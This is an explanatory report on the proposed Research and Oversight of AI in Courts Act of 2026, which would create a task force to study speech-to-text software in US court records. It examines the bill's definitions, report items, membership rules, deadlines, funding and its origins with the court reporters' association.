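# The Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026: a proposed task force on speech recognition in US courts

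## The bill and the court record it concerns

The Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026 is a bill in the US Congress that would set up a 15-member task force to study software that turns courtroom speech into text. Representative Harriet Hageman, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced it in the House as H.R. 7997 on 19 March 2026. Senators Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, and Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced the Senate version, S. 4154, the same day. In June 2026 the bill was still before the judiciary committees of both chambers, with no hearing scheduled, according to *House Judiciary Committee member Glenn Grothman joins as co-sponsor of NCRA AI* (2026), an article in The JCR, the court reporters' trade magazine.

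The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026) would give the task force 18 months to report on questions including accuracy, cost and cybersecurity. The task force would then dissolve, and the Act would lapse with it. No court would have to adopt, drop or label any software unless Congress or the courts later acted on the recommendations.

### What a court record is and why it matters

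A court record is the official account of what people said and did in a case. The Second Circuit's *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal* lists three parts of the record in a federal appeal: the papers and exhibits the parties filed, the clerk's list of events in the case, and the transcript, if there is one. A transcript is the written, word-for-word version of a hearing. Somebody has to make it from speech, whereas the other parts exist on paper from the start.

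A certified transcript is one that a responsible person has signed as correct and that courts may rely on. Under the federal statute on court reporters, 28 U.S.C. § 753 (reproduced by FindLaw), such a transcript is "prima facie" correct, meaning that a court accepts it until someone shows a mistake. Only transcripts made from records that the reporter or another designated individual has certified are official. The statute governs federal trial courts, and each state has its own rules.

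The record matters most on appeal, because the judges who hear an appeal were not at the trial and do not repeat it. A federal court of appeals decides solely on the record and takes no new evidence or witness testimony, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website. A party who argues that the evidence did not support a finding must supply a transcript of all the evidence relevant to that finding. The appeals court's decision is usually the last one. The courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts, and the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100.

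In a hypothetical case, police search a flat without a warrant, which they may do if the tenant agrees. At a pretrial hearing, a lawyer asks the tenant whether she agreed, and she answers, "I did not tell them they could come in." The judge believes her, rules the search unlawful and excludes what the police found. The prosecution appeals. If the transcript omits the word "not", the appeal judges read, "I did tell them they could come in." An appeal court may overturn a finding of fact that is clearly wrong, and the trial judge's finding looks clearly wrong against this transcript. The appeal judges could not detect the error from the sentence alone, because it is grammatical and a tenant might well say it. In a real case, the lawyers' arguments or the judge's reasons would often reveal the error, but they are less likely to if the answer was made in passing and nobody mentioned it again.

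Human reporters make such mistakes too. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carter* (1965), a narcotics case, the transcript had a New York detective going back to a street corner "where Bob, Lee and I entered my automobile". A narcotics agent had not placed any Bob at the scene, and defence counsel used the conflict in his closing speech to attack the agent's credibility. The trial judge checked his own notes and told the court reporter to check his. The detective had said "whereupon", not "where Bob", and the reporter had misread his indistinct notes while dictating from them. The judge refused a mistrial but allowed more time for closing speeches, and the appeal court upheld the convictions.

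The judge could correct the transcript because he had his own notes and the reporter still had the original notes and could explain them. The appeal court added that if the defence had insisted on "where Bob", it might well have had the right to cross-examine the reporter. A certified transcript is therefore open to challenge. Under the federal appeal rules, the trial court settles disputes about what happened in front of it, and the parties or either court can correct an important omission even after the appeal has begun. But someone first has to notice the error and then have something to check it against.

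Having no transcript at all is worse. The federal rules then let the appellant write a statement of what happened from the best means available, including memory. The other side may dispute the statement, and the trial court must approve it. Some litigants in state courts have gone without a transcript because they lacked money. In August 2026 the California Supreme Court unanimously ordered electronic recording when no court reporter is available. Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026) attributed the decision to a chronic shortage of reporters and its effect on people who cannot afford to hire one privately.

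### The people and bodies involved

A court reporter is trained to take down a hearing word for word, usually on a stenotype machine, which has a keyboard for phonetic shorthand. A voice writer is a court reporter who instead repeats the proceedings into a mask microphone, often for speech recognition software to turn into text. Federal policy calls this stenomask reporting, and the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022), the federal courts' manual, lists it among the accepted methods. Speech recognition is therefore already used to make official records, with a trained person repeating the witness's words to the software. Other courtrooms make an official audio recording of the hearing, a method called electronic sound recording. If someone orders a transcript of a federal hearing recorded this way, a private transcription service types it, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Court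 Reporting Program*.

The Judicial Conference, the body of federal judges that makes policy for the federal courts, regulates which recording methods those courts may use. The Administrative Office administers the federal courts under the Conference's direction. Neither governs how state courts make their records.

The director of the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, would appoint the task force. The National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), the US professional association of court reporters and captioners, supports the bill. It has a direct interest in the outcome because speech recognition software could take over work its members do. NCRA argued in its announcement of the bill, *U.S. Rep. Hageman and U.S. Sens. Wicker and Welch introduce legislation*, published in The JCR, that human reporters remain essential to accuracy and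 confidentiality.

### Speech recognition and its three uses in court

Speech recognition software turns speech into text. Developers train it on recorded speech, from which it learns which words usually go with which sounds and which words tend to follow one another. Given new audio, it produces the words most likely to match. ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* (2024) similarly describes the process as predicting likely words. The prediction is often right, but when the audio is unclear, the software can replace the witness's word with a likely one, and the result may read as smoothly as the tenant's altered answer. Kristin Anderson, then president of NCRA, told the magazine that a human reporter who is unsure of a word can ask the speaker to repeat it.

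The bill defines "AI speech-to-text technology" as technology that uses artificial intelligence, including machine learning, to convert speech into text. It defines "automatic speech recognition technology" as technology that does the same job "without using artificial intelligence". In ordinary usage, including that of ABA Journal, automatic speech recognition refers to systems that do use machine learning. Most products now sold as automatic speech recognition would therefore count as "AI speech-to-text technology" under the bill. The software that a voice writer speaks into would apparently count too, even though a trained person has heard and repeated every word.

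How much an error matters depends on how the court uses the text. Discussions of AI in the courtroom often fail to distinguish three different uses.

**Rough live text for the judge.** The software replaces the judge's own note-taking, and the official record comes from somewhere else. The UK Ministry of Justice is piloting such a tool. Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* says it transcribes live and then arranges the text into structured case notes. American federal courts have an equivalent that depends on a human reporter. Since 1996 the Judicial Conference has recognised a "realtime unedited transcript", which a specially qualified reporter's equipment produces during the hearing. Each page must carry the words "Realtime Unedited Transcript Only", and nobody may use it where the law requires a certified transcript. The judiciary's guide warns that errors in the text could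 change the meaning of testimony. Federal courts have thus accepted faulty live text for decades, on condition that it stays separate from the official record. A wrong word can still mislead a judge who relies on the screen, but it does not reach the appeal court as evidence of what the witness said.

*Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts*, a Court News Ohio article, describes how the county's Common Pleas Court, a state trial court, uses speech recognition software to draft transcripts that a person then corrects. The court records every hearing. When someone orders a transcript, the court reporter, Tina Riedel, runs the audio through the software, which drafts the text of an hour-long hearing in less than 15 minutes. She then corrects the draft while listening to the whole recording. Rapid exchanges between a lawyer and a witness often come out so badly that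 she deletes and retypes them. She and Judge Andrew Ballard estimate that the draft halves the time she needs for a certified transcript, though this is the impression of two satisfied users, not a measurement. "Nothing is certified straight from AI," Ballard told the publication, adding that the software is nowhere near accurate enough for that.

When machine text serves as the official record, no one compares it with the audio before the court relies on it. A draft Minnesota bill, *Human Oversight in Creation of Official Verbatim Court Records*, would require human oversight whenever speech recognition software helps to make the official record. In Britain, Sackman (2026), in *Criminal Proceedings*, replied for the Ministry of Justice to a January 2026 parliamentary question on whether AI-generated transcripts would have the same evidential status as human ones in appeals. Sackman said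 the courts service saw significant potential in the technology and was piloting ways for it to assist judges. In US federal trial courts, the statute requires a certificate from a reporter or other "individual", which is an obstacle to using machine text that no one has certified.

A signature alone does not distinguish a corrected draft from a machine-made record. If a clerk certified the software's output after a quick skim, the transcript would carry the same certificate as one Riedel had checked against every minute of audio. Checking the audio protects the litigant, but a reader cannot tell from the transcript whether anyone did it.

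The bill does not draw these distinctions. Several of its questions concern a court record "created or modified by" the software, a phrase broad enough to cover both Riedel's corrected transcripts and text that no one has checked. The bill's supporters also have different uses in mind. A spokesperson for Welch told FedScoop, in *US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill*, that the future could include a hybrid model in which software makes court reporting more efficient and people still review the result. NCRA's president, Cindy Isaacsen, told the same outlet that her profession embraces technology but that the "time and place" for AI is not in making the record. Findings about unchecked machine text would have little bearing on the hybrid model, so a useful report would have to treat the uses separately, even though the bill does not require it.

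### Two common misreadings of the bill

The bill would require the Attorney General, acting through the director of NIJ, to set up the task force within 60 days of enactment. Among outlets that cover government technology, MeriTalk correctly named NIJ, but FedScoop reported that "the judiciary would be required to create" the task force. The Attorney General and NIJ belong to the executive branch. The Department of Justice, which represents the government in federal prosecutions, would therefore choose the people who study courtrooms in which it regularly appears. The federal courts, which already regulate their own recording methods through the Judicial Conference, would receive recommendations from a body they had not appointed.

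The bill covers state as well as federal courts, since it defines the "United States judicial system" as "all State and Federal courts in the ...". The other misreading, that the study would concern only federal courts, began with the sponsors. The full headlines of the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bipartisan Bill with Sens. Wicker, Welch to Examine Use* (2026) and the Senate release, the Office of Sen. Peter Welch's *Wicker, Welch, Hageman Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Examine Use of AI Speech-to-Text* (2026), both include the words "Federal Courts", and MeriTalk repeated the limit.

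That definition includes state courts, which makes the study far larger than a reader of the headlines would expect. State courts hear the great majority of American cases, and they differ in how they make a record and who may certify it. Lawrence County's drafts and California's recording order both belong to state systems, so a study of federal courts alone would miss them. The recommendations, however, would go to "Congress, the executive branch, and the judicial branch", and the final report to the Attorney General and the two judiciary committees. The bill names no state legislature, state supreme court or other state body among the recipients, although these institutions decide how state courts keep their records.

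## What the task force would have to find out

Under subsection (a), the bill's purposes are to give Congress an analysis of the software's problems and benefits, a review of its use in the courts, and recommendations. Subsection (c) adds two duties. The task force would have to assess "policy findings, regulatory findings, and legal findings", which sounds more like a review of other people's work than an order to run tests. It would also have to recommend reforms that keep the software from infringing constitutional rights. The U.S. Senate text includes a litigant's "right to an accurate official court record" among these rights, although it is debatable whether the Constitution contains such a right.

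### The 15 items of the final report

Subsection (e) lists what the final report must cover, and the House version has the same list. The bill's order is somewhat haphazard, so the table groups the items by subject.

| Subject | Items | What the report must address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 1, 12 | Whether records that the software created or modified affect the quality or accuracy of a transcription; whether using the software compromises a record's accuracy or integrity |
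| Speakers | 2 | Whether the software alters what people with a speech impediment, unusual speech pattern, accent or dialect say in a courtroom |
| Costs | 3, 7 | Whether litigants' costs rise or fall; whether court spending rises or falls when the software does managerial and administrative work |
| Security and integrity | 4, 5, 6 | Cybersecurity risks; any other risks; effects on the integrity, authenticity and evidentiary value of stored records |
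| Labels and version data | 8, 9, 10 | Whether a record should carry a visible mark that software made or changed it; whether the mark should be permanent; whether the file should name the tool, its version and the changes it made |
| Vendors | 11 | Whether the courts should issue guidance on choosing suppliers, to protect people's safety and privacy |
| Disruption of hearings | 13 | Whether the software disrupts proceedings |
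| Ten-year outlook | 14 | How the technology may develop within ten years of enactment, and how court policy should keep pace |
| Recommendations | 15 | Any policies the courts should adopt |

The list of 15 items does not fully match the task force's purposes. Subsection (b) tells the task force to assess feasibility, accuracy, privacy and civil liberties, but only the item on vendors mentions privacy, and no item mentions civil liberties. Congress is also supposed to get a review of how courts use the software, yet no item requires the task force to find out which courts use it and for what. The task force could cover both subjects under "any other risks" or in its recommendations. But a report could address all 15 items and still omit how many courts have the software.

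### Overlaps and missing comparisons

Items 1 and 12 both concern accuracy. The main difference is that item 12 covers only harm, while item 1 also allows for improvement. The wording of item 1 is backwards if read literally, because it refers to a court record's effect on the accuracy of a transcription, although the transcript is itself part of the record. The drafters presumably wanted to know whether software makes transcripts better or worse. Item 12 also covers the integrity of the record, as does item 6, so one chapter could reasonably address all three.

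A more serious problem is that neither accuracy item names anything to compare the software with. Software that gets one word in fifty wrong is worse than an excellent court reporter but much better than no transcript. The item on speakers has the same gap. Under it, the task force would have to find out whether the software alters "any comments" by someone with, say, an accent. Any system that makes mistakes will eventually alter one, and so will human reporters, like the one who wrote "where Bob" instead of "whereupon".

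The answer also depends on the audio. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists word error rates (wrong, missing and added words divided by the words spoken) that leading systems reached around 2023 and 2024. For English speech, they range from 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks to 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A yes or no to items 1, 2 and 12 would therefore be of very little use to a court. It would be more useful for the task force to report how often the software errs, in what kind of hearing, and compared with which way of making the record.

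The bill treats costs to litigants (item 3) separately from costs to courts (item 7). This is useful because a court can save money by shifting a cost onto the parties, for instance if it stops paying a reporter and the parties then have to pay someone to correct the machine's text. But item 7 covers court spending only where the software does "managerial and administrative tasks", and making a transcript of testimony is arguably neither. On a strict reading, then, no item covers whether a court saves money by using software to make the record, which is probably what court budget officers most want to know. The task force could still study this, since the bill's general purposes include benefits of any kind.

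The items on labels depend on one another, since whether a mark is permanent matters only if the record is marked at all. The version data in item 10 would include the software's changes to a record, but the bill does not mention changes a person made afterwards. For a corrected draft like those in Lawrence County, a reader would mainly want to know whether someone had checked the text against the audio. The task force could add that question because the bill introduces the list with the word "including".

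One item for the task force is the disruption of hearings. NCRA's president, Cindy Isaacsen, told FedScoop that her local courthouse in Kansas is testing an automated system that has already had outages. She worried that a witness might have to repeat distressing testimony because the equipment had failed to capture it. That is one account from an interested party, and recording equipment and human reporters can fail too. To judge the software fairly, the task force would need failure rates for each method, which the item does not request.

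The ten-year outlook would be the hardest item to get right. Jurafsky and Martin describe two changes in speech recognition. By 2012, systems that combined neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical settings) with older statistical methods had overtaken purely statistical ones. By 2018, researchers had moved on to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. A task force writing in 2011 could easily have missed both changes. The Act would lapse once the task force submitted its report, so nobody would have a duty to correct the forecast.

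### Two definitions for one technology

Every item applies to both "AI speech-to-text technology" and "automatic speech recognition technology". The bill distinguishes the two by whether the software uses artificial intelligence, but it does not define that term.

Engineers do not divide the field this way. Jurafsky and Martin use "automatic speech recognition" for the whole task of turning sound into the right words, and treat "speech-to-text" as another name for it. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) applies the term to "any kind of technology" that converts speech into text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes today's systems as deep learning models (neural networks with many layers), which the bill's second definition excludes.

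Some old machines do fit that definition. Radio Rex, a toy dog from the 1920s, jumped when a sound of about 500 hertz released a spring, and the vowel in "Rex" contains roughly that frequency. In 1952 a Bell Labs system recognised the ten digits, spoken by one person, with 97 to 99% accuracy by comparing each with a stored pattern. Around 1970 researchers learned to stretch or shrink a word spoken at any speed to match a stored template, but neither this nor the earlier methods could transcribe a hearing.

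The borderline case is the hidden Markov model, the statistical method that dominated speech recognition by the 1990s. It treats speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the individual sounds of a language, and uses probabilities learned from recorded speech to calculate which chain most probably produced the audio. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* describes how SPHINX, a Carnegie Mellon University system from the late 1980s, used statistics collected from training data. Learning from data like this is machine learning, which the bill's first definition of artificial intelligence expressly includes.

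A few engineers define artificial intelligence more narrowly. *A Comparative Study of ASR Implementations in Resource-Constrained Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) classifies hidden Markov models as "pattern recognition" and reserves "artificial intelligence" for methods that involve neural networks. *Spatial Speech Perception Systems* (2026) likewise associates "learning-based components" with the arrival of neural networks. Under this definition, older statistical recognisers would not count as AI, and one of them, SPHINX, is still available as an open-source project. But the software that qualified as non-AI would mostly be software that better systems overtook more than a decade ago.

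Other federal definitions support the broad reading. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022), for the chapter on the national AI initiative, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set, and a speech recogniser predicts words. The 2019 defence authorisation act, quoted in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, includes systems for tasks that require "human-like perception". The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) adopts that definition for executive agencies. It adds that all machine learning counts and that no system is too simple to qualify, but excludes systems that only follow human-defined rules. The bill refers to none of these texts, so they would not bind the task force, but the task force might well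 start from them because a Justice Department agency would appoint it.

Every item names both technologies, so the faulty distinction between them leaves no speech recognition software unstudied. But relying on this distinction would cause problems. A survey asking courts which of the two they use would get answers based on product names, and many clerks would report AI software as "automatic speech recognition". Reporting on each separately would leave one chapter nearly empty. If a later law copied the definitions and required labels only for "AI speech-to-text technology", a vendor could try to avoid the label by describing its product as the other kind. The task force could prevent most of this by treating the two as one technology and organizing its findings by how courts use the text.

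The wording raises smaller doubts as well. The bill defines "automatic speech recognition technology" as working without AI "to facilitate communication and accessibility", and it is unclear whether that phrase describes the technology's purpose or limits which uses of AI disqualify it. The AI definition ends with "enabling real-time transcription", which a vendor might cite to argue that software for recordings of past hearings is not covered. That would be strange, since it would exclude Lawrence County's drafts. Both definitions also require human speech as the input, so the study seems to exclude software that turns a stenotype reporter's keystrokes into English, even if it uses AI, but include the software a voice writer speaks into.

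### All state, federal and territorial courts

The definition of "United States judicial system" has no exception for small courts or particular kinds of case. It covers a county court that hears evictions, a state supreme court, a federal trial court and the local courts of Guam. It appears to exclude tribal courts, because they belong to neither a state nor the federal government. It is less clear whether the definition covers immigration courts, which are called courts but are part of the Department of Justice.

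This breadth makes some of the items awkward. Under item 11, the task force would have to determine whether "the United States judicial system should provide guidance" on vendors, and its ten-year outlook would have to cover how that system should adjust its policies. But no single body can do either for all US courts. The Judicial Conference can make policy for federal courts, and each state and territory has its own authorities, so a recommendation on vendors would need dozens of separate decisions before it applied everywhere.

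A trial of speech recognition software in a federal courtroom with good microphones and a technician on call may be a poor guide to how well it would work in a rural county court that has neither. The task force could not examine every court in 18 months, and the bill gives no rule for choosing among them. If it studied mainly federal courts because their data were easiest to get, its findings would be weakest for the state courts, which hear most cases.

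### What the bill leaves alone

Courts could keep buying and using speech recognition while the task force worked, as far as their existing rules allow. The bill itself doesn't ban, pause or permit anything, though Isaacsen described it to FedScoop as a way to "pump the brakes". The federal judiciary would keep its interim AI guidance from the summer of 2025, which permits experiments within limits.

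Most other uses of AI in court are also outside the bill, which is narrower than a 2025 draft. It does not cover chatbots, legal research, draft rulings or the translation of documents. Judges already use some of these tools. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All of them used generative AI in their work, and some used it to summarise long filings or draft written work, as Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported. The researchers chose early adopters, so the interviews do not show how common this is. Welch's spokesperson, explaining the bill to FedScoop, gave the example of Los Angeles County using AI to summarise motions and draft rulings in civil cases, which the bill would not instruct the task force to study.

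The task force would have to decide whether its remit includes summaries made by products that also transcribe hearings, as the British pilot tool does. Items 5 and 6 refer to speech-to-text technology that analyses, manages or stores a court record, but the definitions cover only the conversion of speech. A summary can misstate testimony even when the transcript is correct, which is a good reason to include summaries.

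Translation raises a similar difficulty. Courts are considering using AI to translate written documents, the subject of a webinar described in Thomson Reuters Institute's *Navigating language translation*. The bill clearly does not cover that use. But some speech recognition models, including OpenAI's Whisper, can also turn speech in another language directly into English text, and the bill's definition of "AI speech-to-text technology" does not require the text to be in the speaker's language. The bill therefore seems to cover a system that displays a Spanish-speaking witness's answers in English on the judge's screen, although no item mentions interpreters or the accuracy of the translation.

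## Who would sit on the task force and how it would work

The task force's members would have to settle much of what the bill leaves unclear, so the findings would depend heavily on who they were. The director of NIJ would appoint all 15 members, four who work for the federal government and 11 who do not. This split is not clear from the sponsors' announcements. The Office of Sen. Peter Welch says the task force "would consist of members employed by the federal government", and the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman lists only federal posts.

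### The four federal seats

Under the U.S. Senate text, each federal member must be an NIJ employee, an Administrative Office employee, a clerk of court, a federal judge or a federal prosecutor. The bill does not require a mix, so the director could fill all four federal seats with prosecutors or with NIJ's own staff. In either case, every federal member would work for the Department of Justice. A sensible director would avoid this, because judges would probably pay little attention to the resulting report.

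The only check is that all 15 members must have expertise either in how US courts make the official record or in the technology the courts use to create and modify it. The bill does not define expertise, so a prosecutor who had handled many appeals could probably qualify.

Read literally, the bill also excludes, perhaps unintentionally, the official court reporters whom federal trial courts employ and who take down many federal trials. They hold none of the five posts required for a federal seat, and the outside seats are for people who do not work for the federal government. A freelance reporter or a state court's reporter could serve.

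Federal public defenders on the government payroll are also excluded, although the prosecutors they face in court are eligible. This is odd because the bill's Senate co-sponsor, Welch, described himself in the announcement as the Senate's only former public defender. Defence lawyers in private practice could still take an outside seat.

### The 11 outside seats

MeriTalk described the outside members as experts in court record technology, civil liberties and judicial review. In fact the bill describes only three of the 11:

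- a member of a professional association that specialises in making the official record and in the technology for it;
- a specialist in civil liberty law;
- a serving state judge or a retired federal judge "with experience reversing a ruling" because the official record, in writing or on audio, was defective.

NCRA's members fit the first description, but so do members of the American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers, who work from audio recordings. The director would choose the person, and the association would have no right to nominate anyone.

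It is unclear whether a state judge must also have experience reversing a ruling. If so, few state trial judges would qualify, since it is mainly appeals judges who reverse rulings. If the director chose a retired federal judge instead, the task force might have nobody from a state court, even though state courts hear most of the cases it would study.

The civil liberties specialist would also have to be an expert on court records or court technology. This requirement most naturally applies to each member, though "members" could be read as meaning the group as a whole. A lawyer who has fought appeals over missing transcripts would qualify, but a specialist in surveillance law probably would not, even though the task force must assess privacy, among other subjects. The rule would also exclude a cybersecurity engineer or a linguist who studies dialects, unless they had this expertise too.

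Working court reporters would easily qualify, which fits Welch's aim, stated in the announcement, of hearing from "experts who are actively working in the courts". But the director could then give court reporters the association's seat and all eight seats that the bill leaves open, for a total of nine out of 15. The bill has no voting rule or provision for a minority report.

### The ban on ties to AI providers

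An outside member may not work for, represent, take pay from or have a contract with any organisation that develops, markets, sells or provides AI or "related services". This includes organisations that neither sell to courts nor work on speech. The ban does not apply to the four federal members.

A university speech scientist would therefore probably be ineligible, even one who had never taken money from a company, because most universities with a speech laboratory develop AI. A civil liberties professor at the same university's law school would be ineligible too, since both have the same employer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, has tested speech recognition systems for decades, but its scientists would be ineligible because they are federal employees outside the five listed posts. The people best qualified to measure the software's errors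 could advise the task force, but most could not sit on it.

The ban would also affect court reporters. A reporting firm that sells AI summaries of depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial) "sells" AI, so its employees could not serve. A freelance reporter who takes jobs from the firm could not serve either, even if they never work on the summaries. On the most literal reading, a voice writer who licenses speech recognition software would also be barred, for having a contract with an AI provider. The drafters cannot have intended that, because it would exclude anyone with a paid chatbot subscription. The neighbouring words, "employed by" and "receive compensation from", suggest that they meant people who work for an AI provider, not its customers.

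The ban is broad but has gaps. It is written in the present tense, so an engineer who left a speech recognition company the week before being appointed could serve. It does not mention shares, so a large investor in such a company might be eligible.

Court reporters, whose work the software could take over, face no equivalent ban, and their profession has a good claim to the association's seat. There is a reasonable case for treating the two sides differently, because the task force would advise on how courts should choose vendors, and a vendor's employee would be helping to write the rules for the company's own sales. Court reporters also know things about hearings that the task force needs to know, such as what happens when two people speak at once. The companies could submit evidence without having a seat.

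But a court reporter's income can depend on the findings as much as a vendor's can. If the task force recommended against machine-made records, courts that wanted the software could dismiss the report as the work of people who compete with it. The ban also excludes university scientists, many of whom have no financial interest in the outcome. Barring people who work for companies that sell speech recognition to courts, and requiring everyone else to disclose their interests, would address the main conflict of interest while excluding far fewer experts.

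### Co-chairs, vacancies and deadlines

The director would name two co-chairs, one federal member and one outside member. The co-chairs, not the director, would fill any vacant seat, and they would have 15 days to do it. That is little time to find someone with the right expertise and check for ties to the AI industry. The bill does not specify how to resolve a disagreement between the co-chairs or who would replace a co-chair who resigns.

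The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. The calendar below therefore assumes that the next Congress enacts an identical bill on 1 March 2027 and that the Attorney General takes the full 60 days to set up the task force.

| Date | What is due |
| --- | --- |
| 30 April 2027 | The task force, 60 days after enactment |
| 1 July 2027 | First status report, four months after enactment |
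| 1 November 2027 | Second status report |
| 1 March 2028 | Third status report |
| 1 July 2028 | Fourth status report |
| 30 October 2028 | Final report, 18 months after the task force begins; the Act lapses when the task force submits it |

The status reports would go to the two judiciary committees. These reports would only have to cover the final report's progress and whether it will be on time, so Congress might see no findings until October 2028.

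The deadlines for status reports run from the date of enactment, but the final report is due 18 months after the Attorney General establishes the task force. If that happened on 1 September 2027, four months late, the final report would not be due until 1 March 2029. The first status report would still be due on 1 July 2027, before the task force existed. The bill also sets no separate deadline for appointing members, so the 18 months could begin before all the members are appointed.

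If the task force missed the final deadline, it would continue until it submitted its report. The only consequence of the delay would be another status report every four months.

### Money, staff and access to evidence

Members would receive travel expenses but no pay. Federal members would keep their salaries, and an association could keep paying an employee who served, but a freelance court reporter would lose a day's earnings for each day of meetings. The bill provides no budget or staff, so NIJ would presumably have to supply both.

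NIJ could afford a modest study, at the expense of other research. Congress gave it $22 million for research in fiscal year 2026, and the administration requested the same for 2027, according to the *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* (2026) from its parent office, the Office of Justice Programs. COSSA (2026), a consortium of social science associations that lobbies for research funding, told Congress that the 2026 figure was a 26.7% cut and NIJ's lowest since 1990, even before adjusting for inflation. *DOJ Budget in Focus* (Solomon and Pearl, 2026) reports a 15% cut, but for NIJ and the department's statistics bureau combined. The two agencies also shared about $46 million set aside from other grant programmes in 2026.

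Time may be a bigger problem than money. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) mostly pays outside researchers through grants, which have been slow. *NIJ FY25 Research and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Justice Purposes* offered $2.5 million for research that could include AI in courts, but applications closed in June 2026, more than eight months after fiscal 2025 ended. Solomon and Pearl found that six months after the end of that fiscal year, NIJ's parent office had awarded only about 44% of its $4.5 billion for the year. A task force with 18 months could not wait that long for a test of the software.

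The Justice Department will also stop hiring outside experts to help rank competitive grant applications, according to CBS News' *DOJ to stop using outside experts to help vet competitive grant applicants* (August 2026). If NIJ commissioned a test, the department's own staff would have more say in choosing the researchers.

The parent office's positions fell from 798 in fiscal 2025 to 719 in fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Justice Department moving forward with grant office changes* (2026) reported that the department planned to start merging the office with two other grant offices in September 2026. Congress had earlier told the department to keep those other two offices separate. Because NIJ exists by statute, a merger would not by itself abolish the director's post, but it would be a distraction.

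The President appoints the director of the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), but NIJ's list of directors shows only an acting one, Jennifer Scherer, since January 2025. The Office of Justice Programs' *National Institute of Justice (NIJ)* (2020), an updated web page, still named her in July 2026. It describes NIJ's field as crime control and justice, particularly at local and state levels. Experience with state agencies would help with this study, but evictions, custody disputes and other civil cases are very different from NIJ's usual work.

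The task force would also have no power to compel evidence and no right to court audio. To calculate a word error rate, it would need recordings of hearings and a reliable transcript of each to compare with the software's output. Courts could refuse to provide them, and some hearings are sealed. Vendors could refuse to disclose how often courts had reported faults.

The task force could use whatever courts volunteered, but courts satisfied with speech recognition are probably more likely to volunteer than those that have had trouble with it. It could also use the recordings of oral arguments that the Supreme Court and many appeals courts post online. In those, mostly lawyers speak in turn into good microphones, so the error rates would probably be lower than in a trial court with a frightened witness and three people talking at once. If the director appointed an Administrative Office employee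 or a federal judge to the task force, that person might help it get better audio from federal courts. It would have to request state court audio from each state separately.

### Whether meetings would be open

The bill does not mention the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law on groups that advise the federal government, but that law would probably apply. It covers task forces that a statute or an agency establishes to advise federal agencies or officials, unless all the members are federal employees. This task force would have 11 outside members and would make recommendations to the executive branch. Groups that advise only Congress are exempt, but the task force seems unlikely to qualify because its final report would also go to the Attorney General. The government could still argue for the exemption by citing the bill's stated purpose, which is to inform Congress.

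If the law applied, the task force would have to announce its meetings in advance and open them to the public, unless an official closed one for a permitted reason, such as protecting trade secrets. It would also have to keep minutes and make its papers available, which matters because the bill itself does not require anyone to publish the final report. Anyone, including a vendor, could submit a written statement. The Justice Department would have to provide support services, which would partly make up for the lack of staff.

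The same law requires a fair balance of viewpoints among the members. That requirement could be used to argue against giving court reporters nine seats, but courts disagree about whether anyone can sue to enforce it.

### An executive agency studying the courts

Judges could reasonably object to the Department of Justice choosing the people who study courtrooms where it prosecutes, because it has a stake in what the record contains. Most criminal appeals come from convicted defendants, who have to show from the record that something went wrong, so a gap in the transcript usually helps the prosecution. State judges could add that their courts do not answer to the federal government.

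A constitutional challenge to the task force would probably fail, because the task force could only make recommendations and the Supreme Court has accepted a much stronger arrangement. In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), the Court upheld the US Sentencing Commission. The President appoints that commission's members, who include federal judges, and its guidelines were binding on sentencing judges at the time.

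The task force could not compel evidence, so a court that distrusted the Department of Justice could decline to share its audio. Congress could instead give the study to the federal judiciary, which already has an AI task force. But courts stand to save money from the software, so they are not neutral either. The federal judiciary also has no more authority over state courts than NIJ does. A simpler change would be to keep NIJ as the host and let the Judicial Conference and the state chief justices each nominate some members.

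## Where the bill came from and how far it has got

NCRA had been promoting a version of the bill for more than a year before Hageman, Wicker and Welch introduced it. In February 2025 the association's magazine, The JCR, posted a draft, the *Research and Oversight of Potential AI in Courts Act of 2025* (2025), which had no sponsor or bill number. The draft does not name its author, but NCRA probably wrote it or helped write it. NCRA's *House Judiciary Committee member Glenn Grothman joins as co-sponsor* (2026) calls the 2026 bill "NCRA AI Courts legislation", and The JCR's announcement of the bill uses the draft's title in one place, including the word "Potential".

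### The white paper behind the draft

In August 2019 the American Bar Association urged courts and lawyers to address the ethical and legal issues that AI raises in legal practice. NCRA adopted a similar resolution that also covered voice cloning and audio recording without a stenographer present. It then studied the subject for three years and published a white paper, *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

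The white paper argues that speech recognition drops or replaces words it mishears and makes more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others. It also warns that anyone can alter a digital recording with free software, that hard drives fail and that criminals can hijack cloud accounts. It concludes that "automated transcription has no place" in a justice system dedicated to equality.

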